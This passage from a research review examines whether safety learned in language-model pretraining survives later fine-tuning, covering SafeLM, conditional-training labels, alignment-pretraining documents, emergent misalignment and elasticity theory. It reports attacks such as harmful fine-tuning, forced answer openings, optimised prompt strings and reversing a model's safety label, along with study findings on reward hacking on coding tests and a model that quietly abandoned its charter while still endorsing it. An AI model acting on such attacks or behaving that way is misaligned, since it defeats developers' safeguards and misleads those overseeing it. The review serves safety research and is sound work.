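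Most of the gap that Shang and colleagues measured between SafeLM and SmolLM2 probably comes from SafeLM's shorter training. They treat SmolLM2 as SafeLM's ordinary counterpart and present the gap as a drawback of safety pretraining, but Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 1.7B* model card gives 11 trillion pretraining tokens, about 18 times SafeLM's 600 billion. The original study had a fairer comparison, a model trained on unfiltered data for the same length of time. That model averaged 42.8% on nine ability tests, and the version with rewritten text, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%.

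Even so, the evidence for no performance loss is weak. The unfiltered model scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and 18.8% on the common-sense test, no better than guessing. Two models that are both guessing will get similar scores whatever effect the safety text has. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. That is a small number of problems, but a third of the model's original accuracy. A developer training a much stronger model can't conclude from these results that the safety data won't hurt performance.

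SafeLM's weakness can't fully explain its safety. A weak model may fail to produce a harmful answer, but the unfiltered model in the original study was just as weak and still complied with 38.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

If fine-tuning weakens SafeLM's safety less than SmolLM2's, the cause could be SafeLM's data, its shorter training or both. The comparison among Shang's students avoids this problem.

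### Deliberately harmful fine-tuning

All the results so far in this line of work come from benign fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues also ran a harsher test. They replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and compliant answers, keeping the total number of examples the same. They then asked each model 500 new harmful questions and used a different judge from before to assess the answers.

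With no harmful data in the mix, the ASR was 38.4% for SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training and 21.4% for the student taught by SafeLM. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rates were 57.4% and 51.0%. At a fifth or more, the student no longer had an advantage. SafeLM itself did much better, with an ASR of 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8% when two fifths was, which is still below the ordinary model's 57.4% at a tenth.

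So SafeLM's training seems to slow down an attack of this kind, and distillation passes on only the part of the protection that works against mild attacks. But an attacker has no reason to stop at two fifths. *Beyond Safe Data*, by another group, reports that adversarial fine-tuning raised SafeLM's ASR above 75%.

O'Brien and colleagues ran an earlier and better-matched adversarial test in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, but on a different model. They compared two instruction-tuned models from Maini's group, each with 1.7 billion parameters: a baseline and a model trained on data from which the group had filtered toxic and harmful text. That description fits the model in the second row of the table of ingredients, which trained only on pages with a score of 0, rather than SafeLM, which also trained on rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral education.

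The team fine-tuned both models on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, going through them five times in batches of 16, for 1,218 steps. One attack changed all the weights and another used LoRA. A version of GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work. On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant than the baseline ones. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of compliance before making the real request. Circuit breaking helped both models, but training them on answers that complied but gave wrong instructions did not.

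The result agrees with the finding by Maini's team that filtering out harmful text does little for a model's disposition and may make it worse. It is therefore not a failed replication of SafeLM, although the models come from the same group and the same release. Neither model was trained on rewritten pages or refusals, so the result doesn't show whether the effects of either would survive an attack. The full recipe might still do poorly, because refusal dialogues teach a response that harmful examples could reverse, and 1,218 steps on thousands of such examples is a far stronger attack than a round of training on mathematics.

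Running the same attack on the full recipe and on its unfiltered baseline, which had equally long pretraining, would give a direct answer. It would take little compute because it requires no new pretraining. Locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* page lists separate checkpoints for several versions of the recipe. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, have already compared such checkpoints under an attack that edits activations, and the full recipe held up best on their 100 prompts.

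## Conditional pretraining and safety labels

SafeLM reached its lowest attack success rate (ASR), about 8% after training on mathematics, only with harmfulness tags and SafeBeam. Conditional pretraining with such tags lets a developer keep harmful text in the data without having the model imitate it. With an open-weight model, however, the person who downloads the weights decides how to steer its output.

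### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested five ways of building preferences into pretraining, and conditional training did best overall. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They tried to reduce offensive text, leaks of personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide.

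For offensive text, they split each document into sentences and had a small classifier estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic. A program then put a "good" token before every sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the others. If x₁ to xₙ are the sentences of a document and c₁ to cₙ their labels, training maximises

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This is the ordinary pretraining objective applied to a slightly longer text. It splits into two sums:

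Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | everything before cᵢ) + Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ, including cᵢ)

The first sum trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second trains it to write a sentence that fits the label, which makes steering possible. To generate text, the team started with the good token and then set the probability of both labels to zero so that the model couldn't switch to bad text partway through. They also left 1% of the training sentences unlabelled, which made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

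On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gave the ordinary model's output an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the conditional model's output 0.0011. Filtering came closest to conditional training, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks. Conditional training also did better than ordinary training when another language model wrote prompts over ten rounds to provoke bad output, though the conditional model's score still rose every round without levelling off. In these tests the attacker wrote the prompt, but the team still put the good token in front of it and blocked the bad one.

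### Labels from the start or only at the end

The team also tested introducing labels later in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and trained them on labelled text for the rest. Using labels from the start gave better scores on every task. By the end of training, the fully labelled model leaked 0.0013 personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model that switched to labels halfway and 0.0023 for the one that switched for the last tenth.

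Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made it temporarily worse, which put the models that got labels late at a disadvantage. The effect was visible for about 100 million tokens, a third of what the last model to get labels had left to train on. But even the last tenth of pretraining is a far larger share of training than post-training usually gets. The result is decent evidence that early labels work better, at least in very small models.

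Korbak and colleagues didn't measure their finished models' safety again after fine-tuning, so their results aren't evidence that the benefit survives someone else's fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but only to measure ability. (The conditional model trained to avoid toxicity averaged 71.4, and the ordinary one 72.1.) The closest test is in an appendix, where they stopped conditional training halfway, switched to the ordinary objective and plotted the model's toxicity over the remaining tokens. But that model was only half trained at the switch, and it continued on the same kind of text as before, so the experiment resembles neither an attack nor a typical fine-tuning job.

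### SafeLM's harmfulness tag

Maini and colleagues scattered tags through unsafe passages at a rate of 5% of each passage's length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Because the tag never appears in safe text, the model learns to predict it only around harmful text. The probability the model assigns to the tag is therefore a running estimate of how harmful the current text is.

SafeBeam uses that estimate while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished drafts of an answer, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. After extending the drafts, SafeBeam discards the half where the tag is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

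Suppose four drafts have tag probabilities of 30%, 20%, 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent. But it always drops exactly half, so if the probabilities were 30%, 29%, 28% and 27%, it would keep two drafts with tag probabilities almost as high as those it dropped.

Maini's team tested whether the tag needs to be in the pretraining data. They compared a model that learned the tag in pretraining with an ordinarily pretrained model that was first trained on it during instruction tuning. After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. The team concludes that safety associations learned only in fine-tuning are brittle.

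The comparison probably makes early tags look more useful than they are. The 8% matches the result for the full recipe with SafeBeam. That recipe also includes rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, and the second model seems to have had none of these in pretraining. The first model also trained on some tagged examples during instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that a tag learned in pretraining alone would last. A cleaner test would use the same text for both models and vary only when the tag appears.

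Without SafeBeam, the tags don't seem to improve safety. The model that SafeBeam worked on must have been trained with the tags. With ordinary decoding, it was three points less safe after the mathematics training than the version with all the added text but no tags. The difference could easily be noise, but there is no sign that tagging made the weights themselves safer.

Sam and colleagues found that tags change what is in the weights. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the activations of the model's last layer. The classifier worked best on models trained with tags from the start of pretraining. This fits their finding that SafeBeam also worked best on those models after benign fine-tuning. However, a model that clearly represents the difference between safe and harmful text can still write harmful text.

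### A verdict after every passage

*Beyond Safe Data*, a June 2026 study by a group at Tsinghua University, introduces Safety Reflection Pretraining, which puts the label after the text it describes. A program splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, at the end of a sentence where possible. A small safety classifier labels each passage either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the program inserts the label directly after the passage. After an "unsafe" label, the program also adds the end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there.

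If vᵢ is the verdict on passage xᵢ, the model now learns

Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ) + Σᵢ log p(vᵢ | everything before vᵢ, including xᵢ)

Here the model learns to judge the text it has just written, whereas with Korbak's labels it learns to write text that fits a given label. The group argues that this also improves on SafeLM's tag, which can appear before the harmful words it is supposed to flag and is much less effective without SafeBeam. A model that judges its own text doesn't need a special search procedure like SafeBeam.

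The main model has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Its instruction tuning used the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of each answer and another after each passage of the answer. In one test, the researchers forced the model to start listing steps for breaking into a car. It wrote one muddled step, labelled it as an illegal act and stopped. Training with verdicts reduced general ability only slightly. The model averaged 46.8% on six standard tests, compared with 47.6% for a model trained without them.

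The group also trained versions with verdicts in only one of the two stages. The table below gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with under two kinds of attack that don't change the weights. In the first, the attacker writes the opening characters of the answer. In the second, a search procedure finds a string that makes compliance more likely when added to the request. The group ran this attack on two sets of requests.

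| Stages with verdicts | Forced opening | Optimised string, first set | Optimised string, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The second row matters most for open base models because it roughly describes what happens when someone downloads a base model with built-in verdicts and instruction-tunes it on ordinary data. The resulting model has no more protection than if the developer had left the verdicts out. The verdicts had seemed useful straight after pretraining, when the base model completed 2.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for its ordinary counterpart. That test was much easier than these attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the pretraining verdicts were of little use unless post-training continued them,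 which the group attributes to the large difference between the two kinds of training data.

Including verdicts only in post-training gave most of the benefit. Adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by roughly half or more, partly because the model got better at recognising harm. It identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model that learned verdicts only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

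More frequent verdicts also helped. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, forced openings succeeded 21% of the time when verdicts came every 100 words and 39% when they came every 300. The group found the same ranking of methods in models from 135 million to four billion parameters, though it tested the other sizes on prompt attacks and on recognising harm.

### Fine-tuning with and without the provider's help

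The main fine-tuning result in *Beyond Safe Data* looks like a large improvement. The paper fine-tuned its model with verdicts, an ordinary safety-trained model and SafeLM on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, making several passes over the data. The ASR stayed at 7% for the model with verdicts but rose above 75% for the other two. With SafeBeam switched on, SafeLM's ASR still exceeded 60%, although SafeLM's main published checkpoint may have no tags for SafeBeam to use.

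This result assumes that a company keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The attacker can upload data, but the company controls how the model trains and how it runs afterwards. The company uses this control to mix about 30 examples from the model's original instruction tuning into the customer's data. It also changes the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's message, so that every answer begins with the marker that opens a verdict.

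All three models got the mixed-in examples, but only the model with verdicts had the changed template. The comparison therefore measures the whole defence, including software the company controls. Even the 30 mixed-in examples are a substantial number compared with 330 harmful ones.

The group then removed both protections and fine-tuned the model again:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR with both protections | ASR with neither |
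|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 7.00% | 79.50% |

The last column describes an open release. A person who fine-tunes downloaded weights has no reason to mix in the developer's safety examples or use its template, and many well-intentioned people won't know that they should. The figures above 75% for the other models come from fine-tuning with those examples mixed in, so they aren't directly comparable to the 79.50%, but a model that complies with four in five harmful requests has little protection left. The group states that its method fails under open fine-tuning.

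The model fails because it stops writing verdicts. In the group's example, the fine-tuned model writes a vague tutorial on making a computer virus without giving a verdict on any of it. Fine-tuning on data without verdicts teaches the model to answer without them, and this happens even with harmless mathematics, though more slowly. The template helps because it makes the model start its first verdict, and the mixed-in examples help because they keep training the model to write verdicts.

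In a stronger version of the method, a larger model wrote a short hint after each verdict about what the next passage would say. Forced openings then succeeded only 0.3% of the time. But after fine-tuning on mathematics without the two protections, the ASR rose from 0% to 33.5%, a larger increase than in the version without hints. A model's resistance to adversarial prompts evidently does not reliably predict its resistance to fine-tuning.

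The group ran its fine-tuning tests on a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training, while the company still controlled it. Both this model and the one that had also practised giving verdicts throughout pretraining kept the habit after fine-tuning on mathematics. Under harmful fine-tuning, the first model quickly lost the habit, while the second kept it for longer. Early training seems to make the behaviour more durable, but still far from durable enough for an open release.

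*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar effect outside safety. Researchers pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on instructions. Models that had also seen music text during pretraining did about as well on music after post-training as those that hadn't, but they often retained much more after fine-tuning. As with SafeLM, a test straight after post-training would have missed the benefit.

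### Who controls the label

Labels would be a doubtful safeguard for published weights even if fine-tuning left them intact. A model that has trained on text with good and bad labels gives any passage x the probability

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

and it has learned both terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model expects the next sentence to be bad 5% of the time, and that it produces an insult 0.1% of the time after the good token and 20% of the time after the bad one. A developer who always supplies the good token gets an insult once in a thousand attempts. A user who lets the model choose its own labels gets one 1.1% of the time, much as with an ordinary model. A user who supplies the bad token gets one 20% of the time.

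Leaving out the safety label removes the protection, and reversing it can make the model behave worse than one that never had labels. Neither change requires any training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to control an LLM's behavior* liked the idea of good and bad tokens but warned that a bug or leaked weights could turn the same mechanism into a maximally misaligned system. In an open release the weights are already public, so this risk doesn't depend on a leak.

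SafeLM's tag can be misused in a similar way, because a search procedure that can avoid drafts with a high tag probability can also prefer them. The Tsinghua group's verdicts are harder to reverse because they come after the text, but whoever runs the model can ignore a verdict and let the model continue. These studies mostly test steering towards safety, so it is unclear how much worse a reversed label would make a modern model. The difference hardly matters for insults, since an ordinary base model will write plenty of them if asked.

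The difference between labeling and filtering matters more for hazardous knowledge, because a model trained on a virology paper with a warning label still learns virology. A developer worried about biological weapons would have to filter the data as well as label it.

A developer might avoid this problem by training a new model to copy the labelled model's output under the good token, then publishing only the new model. Lee's team used distillation in a similar way to avoid passing on suppressed knowledge. The new model would have no label to reverse. It would still be open to harmful fine-tuning, and it might lose some of what the labelled model had learned from bad text, but the experiment would be worth running.

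### Newer kinds of label

*Beyond Safe Data* appears to be the only study of conditional pretraining that tests fine-tuning under the conditions of an open release. Other recent projects have extended the method without settling whether safety survives such fine-tuning.

Labels are already used at large scale, though for efficiency rather than safety. The open model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with a line before each text giving its type, language, subject area and source. For about 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict these lines; after that, it still read them but was no longer trained to predict them. This shows that labelling can fit into the training of a large open model, but labels such as "book" or "Chinese" don't identify harmful text.

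*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) replaces short verdicts with brief first-person reflections. Another language model writes one for each document, following a written set of values, and the reflection is inserted into the document after a special assistant marker. The model being trained learns to write the reflections but not to produce the marker. The developers expect post-training to attach the resulting character to the assistant that users talk to. If the base model were released openly, that step would be up to whoever does the post-training, and the Tsinghua group's results for verdicts used only in pretraining suggest that the reflections shouldn't be taken for granted as a safeguard.

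*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different weakness, that a prompt can override a label when both are part of the same text. Its three-billion-parameter model reads labels through a separate component that the text cannot alter. The labels come from a set of 844 features of the upcoming passage, and an operator can turn each feature up or down. When an automated attacker wrote prompts to undo the steering, the model kept 92% of its steering strength, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model steered by written instructions.

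This is an advance for a company that wants its own settings to override what users type. It offers much less to the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model also gets the controls. The team says one advantage of the design is that it doesn't commit the model to any particular values. In the team's main tests, attackers could change only the model's inputs and could not fine-tune its weights. When attackers could write directly into the model's internal activations, as anyone with the weights can, they weakened the built-in steering about as much as they weakened steering added after training.

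Detailed labels also take a lot of computation to produce. Korbak and colleagues expected labelling to need little computation because a small classifier can do it. The Tsinghua group needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to label 100 billion tokens, even after speeding up its software at least fivefold. Castillo and colleagues reduced the amount of labelling by training on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

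## Pretraining on documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data includes many documents about AI, from stories about HAL 9000 to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. When someone prompts a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may predict that the assistant will behave like the AI systems in those documents. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (misalignment is behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend). If the effect is real, a developer could use it by adding documents in which AI systems behave well to the pretraining data.

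In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their ordinary model started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint. The others had the same design and amount of web text and midtraining data, and differed only in their training documents about AI. A full training run cost about $35,000, so the team could afford only one for each version.

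### The questions and the documents

The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one good and one bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them based on articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 based on a textbook on AI safety. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, and random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

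For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents include news reports, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and they explain why the AI system rejected the alternative. The textbook questions had no matching documents. The team trained one model on the good examples and another on the bad ones. In each case, the examples made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. For a third model, the team used a keyword filter to remove most text about AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

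| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | The same, with a prompt asking for good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Examples of good AI behaviour helped the base model far more than filtering did. The textbook questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers, but they have the same author, format and kind of dilemma as the article questions. The bad action is also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time under a normal prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The 6.9-billion-parameter model may therefore have learned little more than to expect AI systems to pick the option that defers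 to people.

In another experiment that supports this, the team rewrote old novels, including Huckleberry Finn, to include a kind AI companion and added about 880 million tokens of these stories to midtraining. The stories raised the scores much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. The team suggests that too much of the stories' text is plot, or that the dilemma documents worked because they resembled the test.

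A model's choice in a two-line dilemma is also weak evidence of how it would act on a long task with tools, which these models aren't capable enough to attempt. The questions are mostly about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. A model could answer all of them well and still help a user make a poison, so a low misalignment rate doesn't imply a low attack success rate (ASR).

### What survived post-training

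The team post-trained every model the same way, with two passes through 2.15 million conversations (about four billion tokens) and then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A well-meaning group that downloaded a base model might do much the same. This post-training was far more extensive than SafeLM's fine-tuning on school mathematics, though it included about 150,000 safety examples.

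Without a system prompt, the advantage of the model with good examples shrank from 36 points to 22. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The team also trained five other versions, varying when it added the good examples and whether it filtered the rest of the text. All five beat the ordinary model.

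The model with bad examples is harder to explain, because it started out worse than the ordinary model and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier to train away later, which is similar to the argument for keeping harmful text in SafeLM's data. But this model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of bad examples stayed the same, and the team found no obvious reason. They also tested adding the bad examples only near the end of base training, which is the version a developer could most easily produce by accident. That model's misalignment rate after post-training was about 45%, well above the ordinary model's.

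Models trained without any of these documents can also score well. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size, which chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time without a system prompt. With the prompt asking for good conduct, OLMo 2 chose it 8% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on good examples. Both OLMo models were trained differently from the team's models, so the comparison is loose, but better ordinary training may provide some of the same gain as the documents.

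Pretraining on the documents modestly lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49% to 45%. The largest drops were 11 points each, on easy science questions and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The PIQA score fell from 66% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

### Adding the documents at the end

The team also tried adding good examples only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after midtraining. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of good examples, an eleventh of what the first model got.

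| Good examples added | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| In midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| In an extra stage after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The team concludes that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the documents late, and the last row supports this. This is useful because developers can run the extra stage on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

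The change between the first two columns also matters for persistence. Post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points when the examples had been present throughout, and by 18 and 14 points in the two models that got them late. Sam and colleagues found something similar with SafeLM's data, where starting late gave good results at release that then faded. The midtraining-only model did worse than both of the others after post-training. Timing alone offers no simple explanation for this, and with one run of each model, it could be due to chance.

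### More harmless training

The team then checked whether further training for ability would undo the effect. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. The team saw no sign of alignment elasticity, the theory that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour.

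This is the longest benign fine-tuning test of any safety-pretrained model discussed so far, and the result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the test's size suggests. The ordinary model didn't get worse either, so there was no damage for the good examples to prevent. The models had also already trained on the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and Fraser and colleagues' work suggests that new content causes most of the harm in benign fine-tuning.

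In an earlier run of the experiment, with about 120 million tokens, the ordinary model returned to roughly its misalignment rate before post-training, while the model with good examples stayed at a low rate. So harmless training undid ordinary safety training in this run but not in the other, and the effect of the good examples lasted in both.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on harmful data gave the opposite result. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether safety training persists, because the fine-tuning data does not cover most of the behaviour that the safety training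 was meant to protect.

Tice's team fine-tuned its models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine or extreme sports. Afterward, a model asked how to make a quick buck suggested stealing cars and selling drugs. Pretraining on examples of good AI behavior gave no protection, since even the models with the lowest misalignment rates before fine-tuning gave answers as extreme as the others did.

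The team did not run adversarial fine-tuning in the usual sense of trying hard to break the models. But an attacker can choose data at least as harmful as bad medical advice, so there is little reason to expect the models to hold up better against an attack. The team has released the models, so anyone can run one.

### Larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, a second on the same number of tokens of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

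On Tice's questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. On most of the conversation tests, models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly, and both did at least as well as those trained on neither. Exceptions included a blackmail scenario, where good examples worked better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where bad examples did. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI speculates that both sets of documents make alignment more prominent to the model, making it easier to learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning.

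This is the best evidence that the original effect is narrow. But OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, and 340 million tokens may have been too few, so adding documents throughout pretraining could still have a broader effect. Other kinds of document may also work better. Researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning.

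*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training data contradicts the documents. It used base models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. A charter tells the clerks to share out the work fairly, regardless of price. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on general instructions, and finally on 8,192 worked assignments in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable.

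When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the last stage with 164 of the assignments (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and compliance fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

A fairly simple explanation is that picking the most profitable crew fits all 8,192 assignments in the altered set, while following the charter fits only 98% of them, so the fine-tuning data favours profit even though most of it looks neutral. The reverse experiment had a weaker result, with a model trained on documents about profit going from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%. The setting is artificial and most results come from a single run. Still, an attacker's data would contradict a model's earlier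 training far more than 2% of the time.

The charter documents did help with rules that the worked assignments never tested. Even when all the assignments favoured the charter, the largest model obeyed those rules only 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. Baines and colleagues conclude that such documents can improve good post-training but can't make up for gaps in it.

### Preparing a model for bad training

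Two more studies from September 2026 tried to prevent emergent misalignment with documents. The first, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), was led by Kyle O'Brien, who also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*. His team added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" marked by that token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. A 120-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average broad misalignment rate of 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but no such documents.

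The result did not hold reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice worked about as well against broad misalignment, and better against the bad advice itself. Both methods also work only if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates, and an attacker would leave the token out.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied the case that matters for an open release, where the developer has no control over later training. They started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and trained it on about 56,000 documents that present cheating on coding tests as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this view could learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning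 that rewarded it for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests.

The documents increased misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. In a separate experiment, however, documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then took on those views. Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had defended the intended view of cheating in direct questions, in debates and under hostile prompts, so those tests did not predict the effect of further training.

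## Explanations from theory and a synthetic test world

Safety learned in pretraining has mostly survived fine-tuning on harmless data but has mostly been lost after fine-tuning on harmful data. Gaps in a model's biological knowledge have persisted better through both. Developers can't test every kind of fine-tuning that people might try on a published model, so it helps to know why some effects of pretraining last longer than others. Researchers have offered several explanations, and one group built an artificial world to test what a model can infer from safe text.

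### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training tends to pull them back towards whatever they learned from their largest body of data. The argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes about

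−log₂ p

bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore amounts to finding a shorter code for it.

A model of limited size can't give every dataset the shortest possible code. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, and a much smaller one D₂, such as safety training. They then add a still smaller dataset D₃, which stands for later fine-tuning, and work out how far the model's fit to D₁ and D₂ shifts. Under their assumptions, the shift is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. Up to a constant,

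|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in its fit, here in bits per token. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

Suppose that a model trains on a trillion tokens and that fine-tuning shifts its fit to that text by 0.0001 bits per token. With the constant set to one, the rule gives these shifts for safety data of different sizes:

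| Safety data | Tokens | Shift in fit (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Added after pretraining | 100 million | 1 |
| 1% of pretraining | 10 billion | 0.01 |
| 10% of pretraining | 100 billion | 0.001 |

When a model's predictions worsen by one bit per token, the probability it gives a typical token halves. Fine-tuning would therefore badly weaken the safety training in the top row, but it would barely affect the same lessons if they were spread through a tenth of pretraining.

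This argument for safety pretraining applies equally to unsafe habits, because pretraining text also contains a vast number of questions that people answer without refusing. If that text came to 50 billion tokens and the refusals to 10 billion, fine-tuning would disturb the refusals five times as much. Elasticity therefore favours pretrained safety only if the safe text is a large enough share of pretraining to compete with text that teaches the opposite. The safe text also has to be much larger than the attack, because the theorem assumes that D₃ is much smaller than D₂. The 305 million tokens in O'Brien's adversarial test would be 3% of a 10-billion-token safety set but three times the size of a 100-million-token one, and the theorem doesn't cover an attack larger than the safety set.

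The theorem itself also has problems. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference, whereas fine-tuning comes last. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the shift. Its measure of fit is defined to rise when compression improves, but the text treats a rise as a decline. The result makes most sense as a claim about the size of the shifts.

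Average fit is a poor guide to refusals, because a model could stop refusing while its average fit to the safety data barely changed. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of a refusal's opening words from near certainty to one in 1,000. This raises the total loss on a 500-token dialogue by about ten bits, or only 0.02 bits per token.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji's team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared on a film-review task when the team reversed the order, training models to be negative and then positive. The tendency to return towards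 pretrained behaviour evidently doesn't depend on whether the later training was good or bad.

None of these experiments put safety data into pretraining, so they don't test whether the same pull toward pretrained behaviour would help preserve safety. The work on documents about AI behaviour comes closer, and its results are mixed. About 5.5 billion tokens of good examples kept their effect through harmless training, but training on narrow sets of bad advice still made those models as extreme as the others. If only the quantity of data mattered, the good examples should have protected the models more.

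### Wrappers

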